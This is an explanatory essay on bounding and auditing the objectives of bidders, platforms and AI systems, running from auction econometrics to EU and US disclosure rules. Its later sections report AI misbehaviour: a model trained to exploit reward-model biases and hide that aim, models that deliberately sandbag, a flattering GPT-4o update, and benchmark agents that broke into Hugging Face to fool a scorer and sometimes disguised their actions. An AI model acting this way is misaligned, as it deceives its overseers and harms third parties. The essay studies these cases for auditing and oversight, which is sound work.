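Economists have used the method to study what bidders in auctions are willing to pay. In an English auction, people call out rising bids until nobody will go higher. In the standard model, each bidder stays in until the price reaches the most they would pay, so a loser's last bid reveals that amount. But real bidders often raise the bid in large steps, or stay silent because the price has already passed their limit.

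Haile and Tamer (2003), in *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, make only two assumptions about bidding. Nobody bids more than they are willing to pay, and nobody lets an opponent win at a price they would be willing to beat. Suppose bids rise by at least $1 and three people's highest bids are $40, $70 and $90. The first person's valuation is then between $40 and $91, the second's is between $70 and $91, and the winner's is at least $90. Haile and Tamer combine many auctions to bound the share of bidders whose valuation is below any given amount. If the standard model is correct, these bounds converge to the true distribution. If it's wrong, the standard estimates can be badly off. In simulations, the 90% confidence band of one standard estimate excluded most of the true distribution, even when no bidder raised the bid by more than the minimum.

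Advertisers on search engines often use software to bid for them, and the software may still be learning. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) therefore assume only that a bidder has little regret, rather than that bidders have reached an equilibrium. Little regret means that no single fixed bid would have earned the bidder much more over the whole period.

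For example, suppose an advertiser's bids win 100 clicks for $100 in a week. A higher bid would have won 150 clicks for $200, and a lower one 60 clicks for $40. If the advertiser has no regret, a click can't be worth more than $2 to it, or the 50 extra clicks would have been worth buying for another $100. A click can't be worth less than $1.50 either, or the advertiser would have done better to give up 40 clicks and save $60. If the analyst allows $10 of regret for the week, the range widens to between $1.25 and $2.20. The analyst can report a range of values for each level of competence instead of assuming the advertiser is perfectly competent.

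Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to a week of data from nine accounts that changed their bids frequently on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. For almost 30% of the ads, some value per click explained the bids with practically no regret. To get one estimate per ad, the researchers chose the value that minimized the bidder's relative regret, and bids averaged about 60% of that value. Choosing this way adds an assumption that could mislead an analyst if the software makes systematic mistakes. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) suggests that the shape of the set can also provide information about the learning algorithm.

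Beliefs are another source of doubt. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani, 2017) develops methods for learning about valuations without assuming that bidders have one particular kind of information in every auction.

### When the model allows several outcomes

In the entry game described earlier, company A could open alone in anywhere from 17% to 81% of towns, depending on which equilibrium each town reached. Ciliberto and Tamer use such ranges to test possible payoffs without assuming which equilibrium occurs when there are several. For each set of payoffs, they calculate a lower limit, which is how often an outcome is the only equilibrium, and an upper limit, which is how often it is one of the equilibria. The payoffs remain possible only if the observed frequency lies between these limits. Economists call these conditions moment inequalities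 because they restrict an average, or moment, to a range.

The payoffs in the example pass this test if A opens alone in 62% of towns, but they fail under any selection rule if A opens alone in only 10%. The analyst repeats the test for every outcome and every kind of town, and keeps the payoffs that pass every time.

Ciliberto and Tamer did this for 2,742 US airline markets in 2001, using simulations to calculate the limits. In one version of the model, 52% of the markets had equilibria with different numbers of airlines, so the older approach of modelling only the number of firms would not have worked there.

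### Sets of rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar tool, the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. For the feed that picks sensational posts 71% of the time, we can describe the whole set with one number, k, if we know the discount factor is 0.9 and ignore constants added to every reward:

| | Ordinary post | Sensational post |
|---|---|---|
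| Calm user | 0 | 0.9 − 0.9k |
| Agitated user | k | 0.9 + 0.1k |

Setting k to 0 gives the post objective, and setting it to 1 gives the mood objective. The choices alone allow any value of k, positive or negative. To bound k, the analyst might make two assumptions. The first is that an ordinary post brings the system at least as much reward when the user is agitated as when the user is calm, which means k is at least 0. The second is that when the user is calm, a sensational post brings at least as much reward as an ordinary one, which means k is at most 1. Under both assumptions, the set of possible objectives contains only the post objective, the mood objective and mixtures of the two.

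Liao and colleagues estimate sets like this for zero-sum games. When the data supply too few equations, the payoffs that fit extend without limit in some direction, so the method caps the overall size of the payoff parameters. Suppose two numbers describe the payoffs, and the data show only that they add up to 1. Capping the sum of their squares at 5 limits each number to between −1 and 2, and raising the cap to 13 widens that range to between −2 and 3. Because the bounds depend partly on the cap, the cap needs its own justification.

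With a suitable tolerance for sampling error, the method's estimate has a high probability of containing all the payoffs in the capped set. The estimation error roughly halves when the amount of data quadruples. But if several payoffs fit, no amount of data will shrink the estimate to a single point.

### Bounds on what would happen next

Bounds on the reward can be much tighter or much looser than bounds on what a new rule would do. In the feed, as shown earlier, a fine for each sensational post has the same effect for every value of k. But if users calm down between posts, the share could be anywhere from 50% to 71% when k is between 0 and 1, and could take any value when k has no limits.

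Bounds can also be tight on bidders' valuations, the most they would pay, but wide on the most profitable reserve price, the lowest bid the seller will accept. Haile and Tamer found this when they applied their method to the US Forest Service's auctions of timber-harvesting contracts in Washington and Oregon from 1982 to 1990. If allowing the harvest costs the government $20 per thousand board feet, the best reserve price could be anywhere from $62.40 to $109.65. The range is wide because profit changes slowly near its maximum, so a small change in the distribution of valuations can move the best price a long way.

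Ciliberto and Tamer also bounded the effects of a policy. The Wright Amendment restricted flights from Love Field, an airport in Dallas, until its partial repeal in 2006. For all the payoffs in their estimated set, they compared the model's predictions for 93 markets with and without the law. In their main version, repeal reduced the share of markets that no airline served by 62% to 65%. The analyst can therefore predict a large increase in service without knowing the airlines' exact payoffs or how they would settle on an equilibrium. After the partial repeal, Southwest began offering connecting flights from Love Field to 43 cities outside the area the law had allowed. This is consistent with the prediction but doesn't test the size of the effect.

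For the platform, the relevant counterfactual might be a feed built only for users' satisfaction. Before tastes changed, that feed would have had a share of b, which is between 0.3 and 0.5. The weight on engagement therefore accounted for between 10 and 30 of the 60 percentage points, if the formula holds and rivals wouldn't have forced the share back up.

### How much harm is compatible with known statistics?

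Companies and hospitals often check an AI system's advice against established figures. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows how much harm an AI could still do after passing such a check.

Suppose 400 of a hospital's 1,000 patients need a treatment. Each correct treatment scores 1, each unnecessary one scores −1, and leaving someone untreated scores 0. Without more information, the hospital treats nobody and scores 0. It then lets an AI use an attribute that 400 of the patients have, and asks the AI how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. The hospital treats any group in which, according to the AI, at least half the patients need it.

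In the best case, the 400 patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment. The AI reports this, and the hospital scores 400. In the worst case, the attribute still identifies exactly who needs treatment, but the AI reports that none of those 400 do and that two thirds of the other 600 do, which matches the known total of 400. The hospital then treats all 600, none of whom need it, and scores −600.

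Given the known total, the score could therefore be anything from −600 to 400. This range holds whatever the AI's objective is, because no report that passes the check can lead to a score outside it. Adding more historical statistics, such as the number of patients who need treatment in each age group, could narrow the range, but the AI could still mislead the hospital within each group.

The hospital can limit the harm by controlling which attributes the AI sees. Suppose that only 300 of the 1,000 patients need treatment, and the attribute the AI sees singles out 100 of the 1,000. The AI can't persuade the hospital to treat the other 900, because at least 450 of them would have to need it and at most 300 do. The AI can therefore cause at most 100 unnecessary treatments, though the same limit prevents it from helping more than 100 people.

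When 400 patients need treatment, an attribute that singles out slightly fewer than 200 has a similar effect and limits the score to between about −200 and 200. If the hospital thinks that the AI is either fully helpful or fully harmful, the best choice depends on the probability that it is harmful:

| Probability that the AI is harmful | Best choice | Score if helpful | Score if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
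| Below 1/3 | An attribute that singles out 400 patients | 400 | −600 |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | An attribute that singles out just under 200 | About 200 | About −200 |
| Above 1/2 | No attribute | 0 | 0 |

The hospital can therefore make a reasonable decision without knowing the AI's objective. The calculation assumes that the hospital decides only once and that the attribute could be perfectly informative. It also requires a probability that the AI is harmful, which the medical statistics don't provide. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly argues that it can be rational to delegate particular kinds of problem even to a moderately misaligned AI, if its better knowledge or wider reach brings large enough gains.

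### What an audit would state

An audit based on these methods would report a set of objectives and the assumptions behind it. For the platform, it might look like this:

| Part of the report | What it would state |
|---|---|
| Data | The share of sensational posts was 60%, and fell to 50% after tastes changed |
| Measured ranges | a was between 0.7 and 0.9, b was between 0.3 and 0.5, and b then fell by 0.15 to 0.25 |
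| Untested assumptions | The platform follows the formula, its weight and a stayed the same, and users would not have left |
| Weight on engagement | Between 0.33 and 0.60 |
| Ruled out | Maximising only engagement or only satisfaction |
| Not settled | Whether engagement counts for more than satisfaction |
| Predicted effect of removing the weight on engagement | A share 10 to 30 points lower, given the original tastes |
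| Most useful next measurement | A more precise estimate of how far b fell |

The auditor should report sampling error separately. Asking more people the same question would narrow the survey ranges if they are wide because only 200 people replied, but not if they are wide because people's answers depend on how the question is worded.

The report should also state which assumption each conclusion depends on. In this example, the response to the change in tastes rules out both pure objectives, even if the auditor is wrong about where the peaks are. But the predicted effect of removing the weight on engagement depends directly on b.

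### Are the bounds too wide to act on?

A wide range can still settle a decision if every value in it leads to the same choice. If a law banned feeds that maximise only engagement, the platform would comply, because a weight of 1 is outside the range. If the law required a weight below 0.2, the platform would be breaking it. If the limit were 0.5, the audit couldn't settle the case. A single estimate of 0.5 would look more useful, but its precision would come only from the analyst's assumption of exact values for the peaks.

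In the timber auctions, the actual reserve price averaged about $54, below the whole estimated range of $62.40 to $109.65 for the profit-maximising reserve price. The lower bound was still slightly above the actual price under the assumption that allowing the harvest cost nothing. The bounds therefore show that the profit-maximising reserve price was higher than the actual one, but not by how much. The Forest Service also wanted to sell at least 85% of the timber it offered. Haile and Tamer found that the reserve price would have to nearly double before more than 15% of tracts went unsold, even under the less favourable bound.

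Raising the price may still not have been worthwhile. At a cost of $20, the estimated gain in profit was under 10% and possibly negative, while at $80 it could have exceeded 80%. The Forest Service also had aims other than profit, such as forest health. A better estimate of the cost would have been more useful here than a better estimate of the bidders' valuations.

When the bounds don't settle a decision, a decision-maker can choose the action with the best worst case. Kim, Kim and Pal (2026) calculate reserve prices for online car auctions this way in *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions*. The rule is cautious, so a regulator who applied it to AI could give up large benefits to avoid an unlikely harm.

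### What if the true model isn't on the list?

The set contains the truth only if the assumptions are correct. Haile and Tamer assume that bidders compete. If two bidders had agreed to take turns winning, one would let the other win at a price it was willing to beat, and the upper bound on the losing bidder's valuation could be too low. Nekipelov and colleagues assume that advertisers want clicks at a low cost. An advertiser that bid high to use up a rival's budget would seem to value clicks more than it does.

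Sometimes the data show that an assumption is wrong. When similar items are sold one after another, a bidder may let someone else win because a better chance is coming. In simulations of such auctions, Kim and colleagues found that Haile and Tamer's original bounds crossed, with the lower bound above the upper one. They replaced the second assumption with one that allows for waiting. In Korean used-car auctions, they then estimated that the option to wait reduces revenue from the first sale by 8% to 11%. But crossing isn't a reliable test of the assumptions. A wrong assumption can produce bounds that don't cross, and Haile and Tamer found that estimated bounds can cross by chance in small samples.

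An analyst can also compare several models, since the bounds from one model don't show how much they depend on its assumptions. Across three versions of Ciliberto and Tamer's model, the predicted fall in unserved markets ranged from 57% to 74%, so the main conclusion held in all three. A more detailed prediction, the upper limit on the share of markets that small low-cost airlines might serve, varied much more. It was 36% to 42% in one version and 84% to 87% in another, depending on whether unobserved influences on different airlines' profits could be related. In the later *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets*, Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer (2020) add pricing to the entry decision and likewise find that the predicted results of a merger depend on how they model the merged airline.

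A single estimate has the same weakness, usually to a greater degree, because it rests on more assumptions. The best response is to report the results for every model that seems plausible, even if the combined range is much wider. For the platform, one such model is that users would leave if it offered any other share. The share might then have fallen from 60% to 50% only because users would no longer accept 60%, and the weight on engagement could be anything from 0 to 1. To justify the narrower range, the auditor would need evidence that users stay when the feed changes, for example from an experiment in which the platform varied the share for some of them.

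## Does disclosing the objective settle what outcomes cannot?

An auditor who can't infer an AI system's objective from its results could ask the company that runs it. Regulators in the European Union already have some power to do this, and a few companies voluntarily publish part of the answer. A company could disclose its purpose for the system, the formula it uses for training or ranking, the code and trained model, or evidence from inside the model about the model's objective. Each would help with a different part of the problem.

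Suppose a feed is full of arguments, and the platform ranks posts partly by how many replies it expects them to get.

| What the company discloses | What this could rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Its purpose, such as helping people have conversations | Other purposes, but only if someone can check the statement | Whether the ranking serves that purpose |
| The ranking formula | Targets that aren't in the formula, such as a bonus for one party's posts | Why the company chose the formula, and what the trained model learned |
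| The code and trained model | Hidden rules, such as a boost for the owner's account | How users, creators and rivals respond |
| Evidence from inside the model | Some mistaken beliefs or habits that look like a bad objective | Why the company built the model, and what would happen without it |

Disclosing a company's formula, code and model does not rule out competitive pressure. The company might favour replies only because its rivals do, and all three would be the same as if it had chosen freely. Evidence of the pressure would have to come from records of the decision or from how the company responds when competition changes.

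### What European platforms must disclose

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires online platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The description must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The law firm Freshfields notes in *DSA decoded 10* that platforms don't have to list every parameter.

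A platform's description of its parameters may not reveal its objective. Freshfields mentions time spent as an example of a parameter. One platform might use it to predict which posts people will be glad they saw, while another tries to increase it for its own sake. Both could truthfully list it as their most important criterion. The reasons they give might reveal the difference, but not if both write only that time spent helps them find relevant posts.

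Article 40 goes further, but applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission and the responsible national regulator can make these companies explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms (text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*). Vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedures. If a request would expose trade secrets, the company can ask the regulator to change it, but must suggest another way to provide suitable data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) finds that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder researchers.

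Researchers also have a right to data that is already public, but Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) show in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that much of it can be missing from what they receive. They used automated accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed during two elections, then looked for the same posts through the companies' research tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts. TikTok's tool provided 32 of the 186 pieces of information that TikTok sends to a user's browser with each post.

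The missing information was mostly moderation labels and signs that a platform had demoted a post or made it harder to share. Researchers therefore get better data on users' behaviour than on the platform's, which makes it easier to wrongly attribute the platform's actions to users. If two posts get different numbers of views because the platform demoted one, an analyst who can't see the demotion may conclude that users preferred the other.

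So far, the Commission has enforced the DSA mostly without having to establish anyone's objective. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The grounds included X's misleading blue checkmarks and poor advertising archive, as Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. X's failure to give researchers public data accounted for €40 million of the fine. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the advertising and data access problems, although a board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient. X has six months to carry it out, according to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

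Other cases concern recommender systems directly:

- AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025 that included more transparency about its recommendations, as eucrim reports.
- The Commission extended an existing investigation of how X manages its recommender's risks, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).
- In February 2026 it began to investigate whether Shein, an online shop, disclosed its main parameters properly (*Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026)).
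- On November 6, 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's feed draws people into harmful "rabbit holes", for example of videos about sadness or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

The TikTok finding is about whether the company assessed and reduced risks, so the Commission can act whether TikTok built the feed to maximise viewing time or sincerely thought people wanted more of the same videos. If the goal is to reduce harm, this is a sensible way to write a law, because the Commission doesn't have to determine TikTok's objective, which it can't infer from the feed.

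### The AI Act's question about optimisation

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document their design choices, including "what the model is designed to optimise for", in the words of Prighter's *Annex XI*. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Open-source models that don't pose a systemic risk are exempt.

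The public never sees this documentation. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies must give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. Businesses that build products on a model receive separate information, listed in *Annex XII*, which includes the model's intended tasks and licence but not what it is designed to optimise for. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications therefore has no right under this rule to know the model's training objective. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking these rules.

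The word "designed" also limits what the AI Office can learn. A developer could accurately report that it trained a model to give answers that people rate highly, but the same report would fit a model that had learned to be helpful, to flatter people or to exploit raters' mistakes.

### American rules on prices and frontier models

US states have mostly required companies to disclose things other than an algorithm's objective. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, makes sellers tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The notice would be the same for an algorithm that gives discounts to people who can't afford the normal price and one that charges each person as much as they will pay.

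California's AB 325, in effect since January 2026, bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and bans coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. A court would have to decide whether there was an agreement or coercion, not what the algorithm's objective was. This avoids the problem of algorithms that arrive at high prices by accident, but those prices may therefore be legal.

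California's SB 53, which took effect at the same time, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must describe its intended uses, but not its reward function. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027. These laws could expose a developer that ignores its own safety policy, but the required disclosures provide little evidence of a model's objective.

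### What X's ranking code revealed

X has published ranking code voluntarily. The March 2023 release, when the company was still called Twitter, contained many separate programs and hundreds of hand-designed features. According to the newsletter article *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a leaked file from the old system weighted a report at about −369 and a reply that the post's author engaged with at +75. One report therefore cancelled out almost five such replies. An outsider could learn from these weights what the company was willing to trade off, at least within the formula.

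The code also contained labels for Elon Musk's posts and for Republican and Democratic accounts. Gregor Wiedemann, a social scientist quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, says the earlier versions revealed a preference for Musk's posts and for Republicans. Twitter said in 2023 that the labels only collected statistics. The labels alone are consistent with both explanations, because a company would count how often Republicans' posts appeared whether it wanted to promote them or to make sure it wasn't promoting them. To tell which explanation was right, researchers would have needed to see whether the labels changed any post's score.

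On January 20, 2026, X published the code of a new system, and Musk promised to update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A May 15 version, described in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), added a pipeline that people could run end to end. The new system replaces most of the hand-designed features with a single model based on Grok, the AI model of Musk's company xAI. The system predicts how likely a user is to take actions such as liking, replying to or sharing each post, and combines these predictions into a score.

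When X released the new code in January, it left out the weights in this score and information about the training data. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking post A and a 2% chance of replying to it, and a 10% chance of liking post B and an 8% chance of replying. If a like counts for 1 and a reply for r, the scores are

A: 0.30 + 0.02r

B: 0.10 + 0.08r.

Post A ranks above post B if r, the number of likes that one reply counts for, is less than about 3.3, and below it if r is greater. Someone who has the formula but not the value of r can't tell whether the system favours posts that people enjoy or posts that they argue with.

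Wiedemann therefore considers the new code less transparent than it seems. Engineers no longer have to write a political preference into the code, because the model can learn one from users. If populist posts get more replies through insults and outrage, a model trained on replies will promote them. Wiedemann thinks this suits Musk, who no longer has to ask programmers for a right-wing slant. That may be true, but the code is equally consistent with an owner who cares only about engagement, as are the field experiments on X's feed.

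### Published values for language models

Some developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024, ranks the instructions a model receives and gives many examples of good and bad answers. It also tells models not to adopt extra goals such as increasing OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in its current form in January 2026, explains more of the reasons behind the company's wishes and relies more on the model's judgement. Anthropic also uses the constitution in training.

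The Model Spec is easier to test, since an auditor can often compare an answer with a specific rule or example. The constitution gives a better idea of what the company would want in situations nobody anticipated. But both documents describe what the company intends, and the model may have learned something else.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days, even though the company's Model Spec already told models not to flatter people. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Someone who had read only the Model Spec would have expected the opposite behaviour. Learning about the new reward would have given them good reason to worry, but they still couldn't have been sure how the model would respond to it.

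The Model Spec was still useful here because it made clear that OpenAI had failed by its own standards, so the company couldn't easily claim that it had intended this behavior. Publishing a model's purpose helps people identify failures more than it helps them determine what the model is doing.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors can find an objective that the developer hasn't disclosed. They gave a language model an objective and asked teams who knew nothing about the objective to find out what was wrong with the model.

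The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. One was giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases, but left a few out of this second stage. They also trained it not to admit its objective.

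The model also exploited the held-back biases, which it had only read about. It would have had no reason to do this if it had merely learned a collection of habits. Holding back biases tests the model in the same way as moving the coin in CoinRun.

Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can sometimes interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

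This suggests access matters a great deal, although four teams are too few to show how much. The training data may have made the task unrealistically easy, because it contained documents describing the biases. If a model developed the same objective during ordinary training, its data would contain no such documents. The auditors also knew there was something to find, which an auditor of a real model usually doesn't know.

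Later results have been mixed. In 2025, Anthropic also built an AI agent to carry out such audits. It found the cause of the same model's behaviour in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many attempts. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set auditors the harder task of telling weak models from strong ones that deliberately performed badly. The auditors couldn't do so reliably, and those who saw only the models' answers failed because the strong models imitated weak ones well. Training on a single correct example brought out the strong models' full abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model had been holding back.

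### One break-in, two motives

An August 2026 investigation shows how evidence of a system's reasoning can distinguish between motives that could explain the same act. In July, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported early on that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. But they might instead have been looking for information about how the benchmark was scored. Either motive could have led them to the same servers and files.

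OpenAI let investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had shared. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive was to understand the scoring, not to steal answers. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents did mention finding solutions to their tasks or obtaining login details.

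What the agents already knew also supports this conclusion. They had worked out how to generate the answers themselves, so they had little use for stolen copies. But they believed a scorer would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they were looking for a way to fool the scorer. In fact, OpenAI hadn't set up this check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

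The attack therefore came from an objective combined with a false belief about how the scoring worked. Better protection for the answers wouldn't have removed the agents' main reason for the attack. Correcting the belief would have removed much of that reason and prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but the agents would have been just as willing to cheat, and could still have done so.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. They couldn't run new tests on the main model. Agents had disguised an action in about 7% of the records, although the investigators saw only small trials of this. The agents didn't seem to try to disguise their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train models on it. If developers started rewarding models for acceptable reasoning, such records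 could become much less informative.

The investigation also didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour. METR has called for inquiries, ideally by independent researchers, into the motives behind serious incidents and how those motives arose.

### Should disclosure be mandatory?

The best argument for mandatory disclosure is that it can turn an assumption into something an analyst can test. Suppose a feed has 70% sensational posts, engagement peaks at 80% and users' satisfaction peaks at 40%. Without disclosure, an analyst who trusts the earlier formula would calculate the weight on engagement as

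(0.7 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.75,

and nothing in the data would contradict this. Now suppose the platform has to disclose its formula, and the actual weight is 0.5. The share should then be 60%. The extra 10 points must have another cause, such as pressure from rivals, a model that didn't learn the formula, or a mistake in measuring the peaks. The analyst doesn't yet know which, but knows that the simple explanation is wrong.

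Voluntary disclosure is inadequate because companies choose what to leave out. X, for example, left out the weights that outsiders needed to understand its ranking. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that disclosure to oversight bodies matters most for understanding the risks of recommender systems. In *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, Budzinski and Karg (2022) doubt that the DSA's transparency rules can prevent the harms they address. These views are compatible, since disclosure may help a regulator understand a system without giving it an effective remedy.

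Many people object that disclosure helps users game a system. The newsletter article about X's new code, published on the day of the May release, was partly a guide to getting more attention. If authors know that the system rewards answering comments, they may answer every comment, however pointless. The feed would then change even though the formula hadn't, and replies would become a less reliable sign that a conversation was worth reading. The risk of gaming is a good reason not to publish every weight, but a weak reason to withhold the weights from regulators.

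A rival could benefit from a public formula, so Article 40 requires regulators to keep trade secrets confidential. Some claims of secrecy deserve less sympathy. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X cited confidentiality when it refused to give researchers public data, while selling equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

A more serious objection is that a trained model may not pursue the objective its developer discloses, as the CoinRun agents showed. A regulator with access to the trained model could test for this, although the model might detect the tests. Anthropic's experiment suggests that regulators should also have access to the training data where possible.

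A regulator can identify an objective correctly and still not know what it caused. If the regulator ordered the constrained platform to adopt a less extreme objective, for example, the platform's feed would stay the same. To predict the effect of changing an objective, the regulator also needs to know how users and rivals would respond, which the company may not know either.
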